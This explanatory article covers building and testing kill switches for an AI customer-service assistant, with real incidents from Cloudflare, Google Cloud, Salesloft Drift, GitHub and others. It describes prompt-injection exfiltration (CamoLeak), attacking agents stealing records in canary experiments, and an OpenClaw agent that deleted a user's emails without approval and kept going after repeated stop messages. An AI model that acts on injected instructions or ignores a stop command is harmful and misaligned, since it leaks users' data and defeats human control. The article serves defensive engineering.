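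A rate limit reduces r. Suppose the shop's assistant makes about 2,000 model calls a day, and the shop limits its key to 60 a minute. Even at $2 a call, a thief could spend only $120 a minute, and the most the shop could owe under the same cap falls from $21,500 to $2,700. The shop has to set the limit to suit its own traffic, because a provider's default may be much higher. SiliconANGLE reports that throttling began only after two minutes in the flood of nearly 200,000 requests described by CrowdStrike (2026).

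Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a key, however fast the thief acts. Sugue reports that Google's investigators recommend restricting each key to certain models, so a key for the shop's cheap model couldn't run an expensive one. Unit 42 also recommends network boundaries, which make a key work only from the company's own computers, so a reseller would have little use for it.

Short-lived credentials end a theft even if nobody notices it. If each token lasts an hour and a thief copies one at a random moment, the token will work for another half hour on average. At $2,000 a minute, the loss is still $60,000, so a fast theft also requires revocation. But in a slow theft like METR's, the thief would have had to steal a new token every hour for three weeks.

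### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

An operator often has to choose before knowing whether an attack is real. The formula for choosing between a full and a narrow shutdown also works here, if p is now the probability that the attack is real, L the loss per minute if it continues, and C the cost per minute of the outage. Switching off is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

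If an attack would cost $2,000 a minute and the outage costs $500 a minute, switching off is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 25%. An operator who thinks the chance is 30% should switch off, even though the alarm is probably false.

The decision to turn the assistant off or leave it on only has to hold until more is known. If reading the logs will settle the question in ten minutes, leaving the assistant on for that time carries a 30% chance of losing $20,000, an expected loss of $6,000, while turning it off costs $5,000.

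The threshold also changes with the time of day. At 3 a.m., when few customers write in, the outage might cost the shop $50 a minute. The threshold then drops to 2.5%, so almost any credible alarm justifies switching off.

The rule assumes a steady loss, so for data theft the shop should instead use the total harm that switching off could still prevent. If a leak of the remaining records would cost $200,000 and an hour's outage costs $30,000, the threshold is 15%. The rule also assumes that the switch stops the loss, so for a stolen key the shop should apply it to revoking the key, not to turning off the assistant.

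L and C also include only the shop's money. A customer whose address reaches a violent former partner suffers a harm that may never appear in the shop's accounts, and an outage may harm customers who depend on the service. An average is also a poor guide for a company that a single night's losses could ruin. Unit 42 warns that stolen AI access can bankrupt smaller businesses, and a business at that risk should switch off at a lower probability than the formula gives.

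The formula also doesn't supply p. The operator has to guess it, and early guesses are often poor. If the operator can only say that p is between 10% and 50%, a threshold of 25% doesn't settle whether to use the switch. The better choice is then usually the one that is easier to reverse. That favors switching the assistant off, because restoring it is easier than recovering stolen records.

### Letting a program pull the switch

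Thieves have tested decoy keys within ten seconds of taking them, and no person responds that quickly. A program can, but it will also act on false alarms.

Suppose the shop receives 2,000 tickets in a day, one of them malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious tickets and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average it flags 0.9 malicious tickets and about 20 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged ticket is malicious is 0.9 / 20.9, or about 4%. That is far below the 25% threshold for turning off the whole assistant, and a filter that did so at every flag would turn it off about 20 times a day. But if the filter only ends the one conversation and passes the ticket to staff, a false alarm does almost no harm, so a 4% chance is enough to justify acting.

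An automatic trigger should therefore have an effect in proportion to how reliable its signal is. For the shop, that might mean:

| Signal | Automatic response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant looks up an order that isn't the ticket author's | End the session and hold its emails | One customer waits for staff |
| A program uses a canary token | Block that program and call the operator | One program stops working |
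| Model calls exceed ten times the usual hourly number | Suspend the key and send all tickets to staff | Every customer waits |
| Someone turns on an AI service the company doesn't use | Turn it off and call the operator | A developer has to ask for it |

The last signal has few innocent explanations. Google's investigators advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident, according to Sugue.

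AI providers have their own triggers, which a customer may not control. Okta reports that some providers respond to signs of abuse by logging users out and removing their payment cards. That limits the theft, but it can also stop the customer's product. In *Unexpected €5k Gemini API spike in under 1 hour*, a small company describes a sudden run of charges one Saturday, after which its access to Google's services stayed blocked while it disputed the bill.

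### Testing canary credentials on AI agents

A canary token should be an unusually reliable trigger because legitimate users have no reason to touch it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested that assumption on AI agents in November. The agents targeted a mock service containing invented records, and an attacking agent succeeded if it exported them.

Ghifiardi first placed decoys beside a genuine weakness, a debugging page that showed the service's real key. The agent ignored the decoys, read the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then changed what the debugging page returned and ran 60 sessions with a different model.

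| What the debugging page returned | Sessions with a successful export | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because Ghifiardi had removed the page | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for every export prevented. The canary stopped no additional exports, but it identified the attacker and triggered a block in 19 sessions. It worked because it was where the attacker was already looking, unlike the first set of decoys.

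A later experiment ran a group of agents on the service at once, each with its own signed identity. Three of the five attackers used the canary key, and the system cut them off 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the page served it. Most of that time passed before the agents used the key, since the system blocked each one on first use. It refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access.

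The response itself can be much faster. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacking program logged in to a decoy server. The decoy raised an alert, and the system refused the attacker's next export at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, although the attacker held a valid key. That time includes detection, decision, action and propagation for that one client. All 100 requests that a legitimate program made afterwards succeeded.

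The canary also caught a legitimate agent in one run. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead of its own, and lost its access. In another run, the legitimate agent saw the canary and left it alone. A language model may use whatever looks helpful, so a company with many agents can't assume that only thieves use its decoys. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong but inconclusive evidence and keeping the response narrow and reversible. The system in the study blocked one client for 15 minutes.

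These small experiments used one artificial target and two models far smaller than the ones companies usually rent, and Ghifiardi ran each group attack only once. In the run with the three captures, all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that didn't exist, so the attackers would have failed even without the canary. The study supports the claim that an alert can cut off one client quickly, but it gives no usable rate of false alarms for a real company.

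### Setting off the trigger on purpose

Anyone who learns what sets off an automatic switch can trigger it to cause an outage. Besides sending suspicious tickets, an attacker could forge an alert or run up charges until a cap stops the service. A malicious ticket could also get the shop's own assistant to use a canary token, and if the switch responded by revoking the assistant's credentials, the attacker would have shut the assistant down with one message.

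To guard against forged alerts, Ghifiardi's system accepts alerts only from the decoy server's known address, requires a digital signature, and rejects any alert that is more than 30 seconds old or that it has already received. It also ties each block to an identity that the client can't fake, so that an attacker can't get someone else blocked. Ghifiardi notes that blocking an internet address can cut off innocent clients who share it.

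These checks don't help when the alert is genuine and the attacker provoked it. The shop can limit the damage by restricting automatic blocks to one customer account or session, and by requiring two independent signals before a program turns off the whole assistant. Those signals might be a flagged ticket and an email addressed to someone other than the customer. Blocks that expire automatically also help, provided a person reviews each one before it ends. A stolen key is an exception, because the thief could wait for the block to expire.

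### Who may act at night

In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a small Polish taxi-dispatch company describes an attack that began just after 3 a.m. Polish time on 10 July and lasted 90 minutes. The thief sent more than a million requests, about a third of which failed, apparently because of a rate limit. The rest cost the company about $155 a minute, and the attack ended before most of its staff would have been awake.

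For a person to stop such an attack, the company has to let whoever is on call turn off any AI feature and revoke any of its credentials without approval. If an incident commander has the final say, as in CoSAI's sample chart, the commander has to delegate the decision in advance. At $2,000 a minute, waiting half an hour for a manager costs $60,000, while half an hour of unnecessary outage costs $15,000 by day and much less at night.

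The person on call also needs to know that a reasonable false alarm won't count against them. Someone who expects blame for an outage will delay to look for more proof, however good the alarm is. Written thresholds help because the person on call can point to the rule they followed. That person also needs their own login to the provider's account, the database and the flag system, since permission to revoke a key is useless if the only colleague who can log in is asleep.

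A small shop with nobody on call overnight can lower its rate limit for those hours, turn off refunds and email when the last employee leaves, and let the assistant save drafts for the morning. Automatic triggers can then be stricter than during the day, because an outage at night does little harm.

Permission to use the kill switch should not include permission to loosen a limit. Raising a spending cap or restoring a revoked credential can wait for a second person's approval, and requiring it prevents a thief who takes over the on-call account from removing the cap alone.

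## How can a kill switch fail?

Even when an operator uses a kill switch promptly, the AI feature may keep running, or the switch may break something else. Two of the best-documented failures happened at Cloudflare and Google Cloud in 2025. Neither was an AI incident or an attack, but the shop's switches could fail in the same ways.

### An untried combination: Cloudflare

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter out malicious requests. On 5 December 2025, the company was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, but no customer traffic depended on it, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, as Cloudflare (2025) explains in its report on the outage.

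The kill switch makes servers skip a chosen rule. Staff had used it in earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure. But this rule was an "execute" rule, which runs a further set of rules, and nobody had applied the switch to that type before. The servers correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code tried to read the results of the further rules, which didn't exist. The code failed, and visitors got an error page.

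The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The mistake had been in the code for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

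The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose an operator turns off refunds, but the code that writes the customer's reply still requires a refund number. Every ticket about a refund would then fail, possibly before it reached the staff queue. Developers can prevent this by making each part of the application accept "skipped" as a normal result. They can also test every combination of switches on a test copy of the application. Seven on/off switches have 2^7 = 128 possible settings, so a program could try ten typical tickets on each setting in only 1,280 runs.

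Cloudflare releases ordinary software changes gradually, but its kill switch orders reach every server within seconds. It now plans to add health checks and quick rollback for these orders. A long rollout would make a kill switch too slow for an emergency, but the shop could change one server first, watch it for errors for ten seconds, and then change the rest.

### A button that took 40 minutes: Google Cloud

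Google checks that every request to its cloud services comes from a customer who has permission and is within quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added new code to the program that makes these checks, along with a "red button" that could turn it off. Google did not put the code behind a feature flag. The code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, so it did not run while Google installed it region by region.

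On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields was added to Google's systems. They copied it worldwide within seconds, and the checking program crashed in every region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reprints Google's account of what followed.

| Time from the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
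| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The button was ready |
| 40 minutes | It had taken effect everywhere, and smaller regions were recovering |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The largest affected region had recovered |

About 30 of the first 40 minutes passed after the engineers knew what was wrong. A better alarm would have saved little time, because the switch was slow to prepare and roll out. The last delay came when so many copies of the program restarted at once in the larger regions that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not made them wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again.

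Customers were affected for the longer period. According to Kyrala (2025) in *Incident Review*, the effect on GitLab, which hosts software projects, lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes.

Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in testing, because engineers would have turned the new code on gradually, starting with internal projects. It now requires flags, off by default, for all changes to critical programs. The shop can apply the same rule to new tools. Before developers release a tool, the person on call should turn it off in a test copy without a programmer's help, while someone times how long it takes from the decision to the tool's last action.

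### A stop message that is only a request: OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but when the agent ran on her much larger real inbox, it began deleting emails without her approval.

In the account and chat that Willison reproduces, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

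Yue blamed compaction for the lost instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the application replaces older parts with a summary. In this case, the summary left out the instruction to wait.

Her stop messages failed for a different reason. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, the software passes a message sent during a task to the model as guidance at its next call. Only certain exact phrases, sent alone, make the software itself abort the task. According to readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, a plain "stop" was already one of them, but Yue had added more words. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), published within days, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, and the software now accepts the phrases with capitals and exclamation marks.

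Ordinary code now handles those two phrases instead of the model, but stopping the agent still depends on the user using the right words. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so it would go to the model. To end programs the agent has left running in the background, OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent, which again relies on the agent to carry out a request.

A control has to be outside the model because a rule in the prompt is text that the model may weigh against other text. Compaction can drop the rule, and an injection can contradict it. Storing the rule in the agent's memory file protects it from compaction, but the model can still ignore it, and an agent that can edit the file may change it. A second agent assigned to watch the first can also misread or lose its instructions. Code that checks a flag before each tool call doesn't depend on what the model has read.

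Developers can test this by replacing the model with a short script that requests a refund on every ticket. If refunds continue after the operator uses the switch, some part of the control relies on the model to stop requesting them. With a real model, the refunds might stop for reasons unrelated to the switch, making a broken switch appear to work.

### A switch behind the attacker's login

Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens all their internal services. If the shop's flag page, provider account and staff chat are all behind it, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can turn the assistant back on, remove the on-call person's permissions, and read the team's plans in the chat. If the login service failed, staff would be locked out even without an attacker.

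The usual remedy is a "break-glass" account, an emergency login that does not go through single sign-on. It has its own password and a physical security key, and using it alerts several people. Cloudflare lists better break-glass access for both customers and staff among its fixes. Like the on-call employee, whoever uses the shop's emergency account should be able to turn features off and revoke credentials but not turn anything back on.

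The assistant's own credentials must also not allow it to change the flags that disable its tools. An agent that can run commands on the server where those flags are stored could follow an injected instruction to turn its tools back on.

The shop can test this by suspending the on-call employee's normal account and asking them to turn off refunds. It can also log in as the assistant and try to change a flag, which the flag service should refuse.

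### Copies that the switch misses

An owner may turn off one copy of a feature and leave others running. The shop might run the assistant in two regions with separate flag settings. A phone app might still be using last week's settings, or a nightly job that emails customers about open tickets might never check the flag. Website developers may be using a second provider key that the security team doesn't know about.

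Scheduled tasks can restart harm that seemed to be over. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes Anthropic's description of how scheduled tasks worked in its Cowork agent in February. If the desktop app was closed when a task was due, the agent skipped the task and ran it automatically when the user reopened the app. Someone who closed the app to stop a harmful task could therefore start it by reopening the app to investigate.

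Companies also lose track of agents, and they don't build kill switches for agents they don't know they have. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes agents that stay in place after their job is finished and keep their permissions and credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, which ran the survey, calls this "retirement debt".

A list written from memory will omit whatever its writers have forgotten. Provider bills, the database's record of active tokens, and the payment system's list of programs allowed to issue refunds are better starting points. The shop can also put a second switch in the payment system, which handles every refund. Setting it to reject refunds from the assistant's account blocks refunds from every copy that uses that account, including forgotten ones.

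The test should take its results from the same place. After turning refunds off, staff should read the payment system's log, because the application's log covers only the copies of the application that they know about. To check that a revoked credential no longer works, they should try to use it, because a management page may not list every token, as Cline's maintainers found.

### Losing contact with the flag service

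A kill switch can fail when the application can't reach the service that stores its flags. The application fails open if it then treats the feature as on, and fails closed if it treats the feature as off. If it fails open, the kill switch won't work during a network fault, and an attacker who can block the connection can cause that fault on purpose.

After their outages, Cloudflare and Google decided to make more of their systems fail open. When a Cloudflare server finds a corrupt configuration file, it will return to a known good state or pass traffic on without scoring it for risk. Google wants requests to go through even if a quota check fails. This makes sense for companies whose mistaken refusals can take thousands of websites offline, but when a refund tool mistakenly refuses a request, it only sends a ticket to staff. If the flag service is down, the shop's assistant can keep answering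 questions about delivery times, but refunds and email should fail closed.

Failing closed at the first missed connection would cause constant small outages. The shop can avoid them by making each "on" setting expire after a set time. Suppose servers refresh their flags every 30 seconds and an "on" setting lasts two minutes after the last successful refresh. A server that loses contact then stops issuing refunds within two minutes, but an interruption of less than a minute doesn't affect customers.

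A kill switch can also fail when a setting is missing. If the flag is named "refunds disabled" and the program reads a blank as "no", refunds stay on. Naming the flag "refunds allowed" makes the same blank turn them off. The switch can also fail after a server restarts, because the server has no saved settings and may use a default that a developer wrote into the code months ago.

To test this, staff turn refunds on in a test copy, cut its connection to the flag service, and check whether refunds stop on time. They then restart a server while the connection is down and check that refunds stay off.

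### Features that belong to a supplier

During the Google outage, Ventrata, which had no red button of its own, told its customers that some checkout orders and payments might be failing and that it had no estimate of when Google would fix the problem. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first official notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some Google Cloud customers also lost their monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud.

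A company that buys software with AI built in may be in the same position. If the shop's ticketing software comes with an AI feature that summarises every ticket, only the supplier may be able to turn it off. EchoLeak was one such case, since Ravia knew of no setting that Copilot's customers could have used to prevent the attack.

Before buying, the shop should ask whether its own administrators can disable the AI feature separately, how long that takes, and who answers the supplier's emergency line at night. It should also keep control of the supplier's access. If the software reads orders with an OAuth token that the shop issued, the shop can revoke the token without the supplier's help, though this may also disable the rest of the product. Staff can test this with a trial account by revoking the token, creating a new order and checking that the supplier's feature can't find it.

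### How many organisations can stop an AI system?

ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, security and governance. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* also found that only 12% said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. At least 20% of respondents therefore thought they could stop a system within an hour even though they reported no such process.

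The 56% who answered "don't know" are a measure of awareness more than ability, because an auditor may not know how long a shutdown takes even if the engineers do. The 12% figure is more informative, although it is also self-reported.

Security companies' surveys give figures of a similar size. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) covers 459 professionals, mostly at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It gives the share of organisations with an AI kill switch as 21% in the text but 30% in a table. In the same survey, 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent, and 19% of organisations had never tested revoking a third party's access. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports a Salt Security survey in which 17.5% of organisations could interrupt agents automatically, a stricter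 standard than having a person who can do it.

These surveys support the claim that regular testing is uncommon, but they can't show how many switches would work, because none of them involved observing a switch in use.

### A drill for the shop's assistant

The shop can combine most of these tests in one exercise of about two hours. The exercise runs on a copy of the application that has its own credentials, invented customers, and test payment and mail systems. A script replaces the model and requests a refund and an email on every ticket. The employee on call knows the drill will happen that week but not when, and an observer takes the times from the payment and mail logs.

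| Step | What the observer should see | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a refund ticket every five seconds, leave ten refunds in the queue, and suspend the on-call employee's normal login | Refunds and emails going out | Several of each in the first minute, so a later silence means something |
| 2. Raise the alarm | The employee uses the emergency login to turn off refunds and email | Both off within five minutes of the alarm |
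| 3. Keep sending tickets, including one that says a manager has turned refunds back on | The script still asks for refunds, and the application refuses | No refund or email later than 60 seconds after the switch, queued ones included; refusals in the log |
| 4. Use the rest of the application | Lookups and staff pages work, and tickets reach the staff queue | No new errors; no ticket lost |
| 5. Open a phone app that has been closed since before the drill, send tickets through the second region, and run the nightly job | Each copy finds the tools off | No refund or email from any of them |
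| 6. Turn the tools back on, cut the connection to the flag service, then restart one server | Refunds and emails stop with nobody acting | Both stop within two minutes and stay off after the restart |
| 7. Revoke the test provider key and database token, and keep trying both from an outside computer | Some requests may succeed at first | Every request refused once the delay the shop has allowed for that service is over |

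A refund that appears four minutes after the switch is used is a useful drill result, because the payment log shows which program sent it. The observer should record the actual times as well as whether each test passed. If turning the tools off took 50 seconds in March and four minutes in June, the shop can find out why before the next drill fails.

A test copy may lack the forgotten programs and old phone apps that cause trouble in the live system. The shop should therefore repeat the second, third and fourth steps on the live assistant at a quiet hour, with the real model, one test customer, and staff ready to take tickets. It should run the drill again whenever developers add a tool or a connector, even if the last drill went perfectly, because Cloudflare's switch had also worked in earlier incidents, on other types of rule, before it failed.

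## What have companies switched off in real incidents?

Between June 2025 and November 2026, Salesloft took down an entire AI chat product, GitHub removed images from an assistant's replies, Asana disconnected AI tools from its customers' data, and OpenRouter dropped three model providers. Salesloft was responding to stolen tokens and GitHub to a prompt injection. Asana's and OpenRouter's cases involved neither an injection nor the theft of an application's own key, but the shop might also need switches like theirs. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a restriction that users turn on as a precaution.

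### Salesloft Drift: a whole product

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of Salesloft's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales contacts and support cases, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft's security notices page, the *Trust Center*, summarizes the investigation by Google's Mandiant team and dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Until June, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for its customers' connections. None of these steps involved the chatbot's language model.

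The tokens let the attackers read customers' Salesforce data directly. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates these thefts from 8 to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Several companies then turned things off.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What changed |
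|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | They revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store |
| 28 August | Google | It revoked Drift's tokens for Google email accounts and disabled the link between Drift and Google Workspace |
| By 31 August | Salesforce | It cut Drift off from Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, and also cut off Salesloft's separate sales platform |
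| 5 September, 6 a.m. Eastern time | Salesloft | It took the whole of Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft | It brought Drift back, and restored links to other companies' software gradually |

Salesloft announced in its first notice that it had detected the problem that day and had already revoked the Salesforce connections. This was 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last one that Larsen and colleagues could date, so revoking the connections faster after detection would have prevented almost none of the thefts.

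Earlier detection or a stricter limit on where connections could come from could have helped. Salesloft told other software companies that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Many of the attackers' addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A customer that had already restricted its Drift connection to the published list would have refused those connections, even though the tokens were valid.

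The revocation on 20 August was also too narrow. Salesloft at first told customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature, which they had used on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The narrow revocation left the email tokens working for another eight days, although the known email thefts happened before it.

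Salesloft could invalidate everyone's OAuth tokens at once by replacing the keys it managed centrally. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to log in to each of those services and revoke the keys themselves.

#### Why customers had to replace other secrets

Revoking Drift's tokens cut off access to Salesforce, but the attackers still had the data they had already copied. Some of it contained more credentials, because support cases are free text and customers reporting a fault may paste in a password or key. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because after each theft the attackers searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

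If a shop's employee had once pasted an Amazon key into a support case, the attackers could still use that key after 20 August, because it had no connection with Drift. Customers therefore had to search their Salesforce records for anything that looked like a secret and replace what they found. Cloudflare, whose support case text was stolen between 12 and 17 August, replaced 104 API tokens, according to Particle.news' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline*. The attackers had deleted their query jobs to hide the thefts, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still check them for evidence.

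The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never linked it directly to Salesforce, which was the dangerous connection. It still replaced all its Drift-related secrets and asked its suppliers whether the incident had affected them. One supplier's system held limited support data about 20 of Sophos's customers.

#### What the September shutdown added

On 5 September, the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites, and Drift's email and other features stopped working. The code customers had installed stayed on their pages but no longer loaded anything. Drift was offline for 11 days.

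Salesloft had already invalidated the OAuth tokens before the shutdown, which it said was for a full review and stronger security. In that sense, the shutdown was more eradication and recovery than containment. Salesloft also announced it in advance, which helps customers who need to rearrange their websites but warns any attacker who still has access.

The attackers may have remained active after the Salesforce revocation. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, 16 days after the revocation. The Cloud Security Alliance says the attackers had kept a separate identity so they could return if they lost their stolen tokens.

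Salesloft's separate sales platform stayed on throughout, but Salesforce cut its link to the platform as a precaution, with no evidence that anyone had misused the link. Staff could still make calls and send emails, and the platform's AI agents worked from the last copy of the Salesforce data. But new activity did not reach Salesforce, and the sales forecasts were unavailable. When Salesforce restored the link in September, Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile two sets of records before turning data exchange back on.

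Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the sales platform. The precaution therefore inconvenienced customers over a small threat, although Salesforce could not have known in August how small it was.

### GitHub Copilot Chat: images only

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot Chat, answers programmers' questions about their code and has the same access to private projects as the person asking. In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security found that text hidden in a proposed code change could make the assistant leak private code through images in its replies, much as EchoLeak did with Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one test, the researcher got Copilot to search a private project for Amazon cloud keys and send out the result, so the same injection could have been used to steal credentials.

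Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub responded to a demonstrated attack, with no known victims, by removing all images from Copilot Chat's replies. The change was in place by 14 August. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub also blocked the route the researcher had used through its image service.

The assistant kept answering questions and suggesting code, so users lost very little. GitHub had blocked even less in 2024, after a similar leak in Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code. Willison explains in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that it blocked images only from sites it didn't trust. A similar rule would not have been enough in 2025, because the images in Legit Security's demonstration came through GitHub's own service. GitHub instead removed every image, so it no longer had to decide which ones were safe.

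Removing images left the prompt injection in place. Legit Security had also used the hidden text to make Copilot recommend a malicious package and produce a link that sent out private data when clicked, and neither attack needed images. The shop would have the same problem if it blocked images but left clickable links in its assistant's replies.

The fix came six to eleven weeks after the flaw was discovered in June. An attacker who had found the same flaw could have used it during that time. A flag that hides images would have protected users until the fix.

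### Asana: one connector

Asana makes software for tracking teams' projects and tasks. On 1 May 2025, the company released a connector that let customers' AI tools work with this data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI applications to other software. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug that could show one company's data to users at another.

A bug caused the Asana exposure, not prompt injection or stolen credentials. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's statement that the exposure did not result from "a hack or malicious activity" and reports no sign that anybody exploited the bug. The case is useful because Asana turned off only a connector, and the shop might likewise disconnect only its customer database.

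Asana took the connector offline for every customer on the day it found the bug. The bug could have exposed tasks, comments, project and team details, and uploaded files, but only those that each connector user had permission to access. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

The connector came back on 17 June, 13 days later. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status updates, shows that Asana called the outage "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentioned a bug in those updates on 16 June. Asana informed potentially affected customers the same day. Until then, customers whose AI tools had lost their connection had no reason to check those tools for other companies' data.

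The bug seems to have been in the connector from its release, 34 days before Asana found it. Turning the connector off could not retrieve anything people had already seen. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the connector and delete whatever didn't belong to them.

That request is harder to meet with an AI tool than with an ordinary program, because the tool may have copied a stranger's task into a summary, a saved chat or its memory, where it no longer looks like a record from Asana. Each customer also had to reconnect by hand. UpGuard quotes Asana as saying it wanted customers to have full control over when that happened.

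### OpenRouter: three model providers

OpenRouter sells access to models hosted by many companies. An application sends its prompt to OpenRouter, which passes it to one of those companies. OpenRouter therefore controls the model route, as the term is used for the shop's switches.

In November 2026, OpenRouter dropped three providers after a test by Dragos, which used fake secrets, revealed that prompts had been stolen. The test ran from July to November, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers and of providers in AI marketplaces reading customers' prompts without permission, so in some cases the company that ran the model may have been responsible.

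As a milder step, OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) from the list available to customers who require "Zero Data Retention", according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Zero Data Retention means that the provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts. The endpoints could presumably still serve customers who had not asked for that protection.

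These attackers stole the prompts that applications had sent to the model. They did not need to take over the model with a prompt or steal the key applications used to call it. Dropping the providers kept later prompts from the attackers, and applications could continue with other hosts, but it did not recover the months of prompts already stolen. If the shop had used one of the three providers, it would have had to treat every customer record in those prompts as exposed and replace any credential that appeared in them.

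The outage was probably small for customers who could use the same model elsewhere. Applications that relied on something only one of these providers offered would have needed a different model and new tests. KBY Technologies reported the removals on 22 November.

### Lockdown Mode: a restriction in advance

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and health care plans on 13 February 2026, and began extending it to personal and small business accounts on 4 June. OpenAI designed it for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

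The mode closes routes by which an injected instruction could send data out of ChatGPT.

| Function | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT can use only stored copies of pages |
| Images | Ordinary replies may not show images, and ChatGPT cannot fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, an editing window | It cannot use the network |
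| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though ChatGPT can still work on files the user uploads |
| Apps linked to personal and small business accounts | The mode blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections |
| Apps in a workspace that a company manages | The company's administrator decides which apps and actions to allow |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
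| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model detecting an attack. Willison wrote that the mode looked "really good" to him.

Administrators still have to judge which apps are safe. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, and writing is most dangerous when an outsider might see the result. For the shop, adding a private note to an order would be safer than posting a public reply to a review, although both are write actions.

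Lockdown Mode is a standing restriction that a user can turn on without waiting for an alarm, and it stays on until somebody turns it off. It normally covers only people who have chosen it or whose administrator has assigned it to them, so it would not contain an attack on everyone else. A person can also turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient when one task needs live search, but an emergency switch that any user could reverse would be of little use.

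A company could adapt the mode for emergencies. Administrators apply it by assigning people a role whose limits hold even if another role would allow the action. If an injection were spreading through the company's documents, an administrator could assign the role to all staff until somebody found the source. The administrator would have to create the role and choose its permitted apps beforehand.

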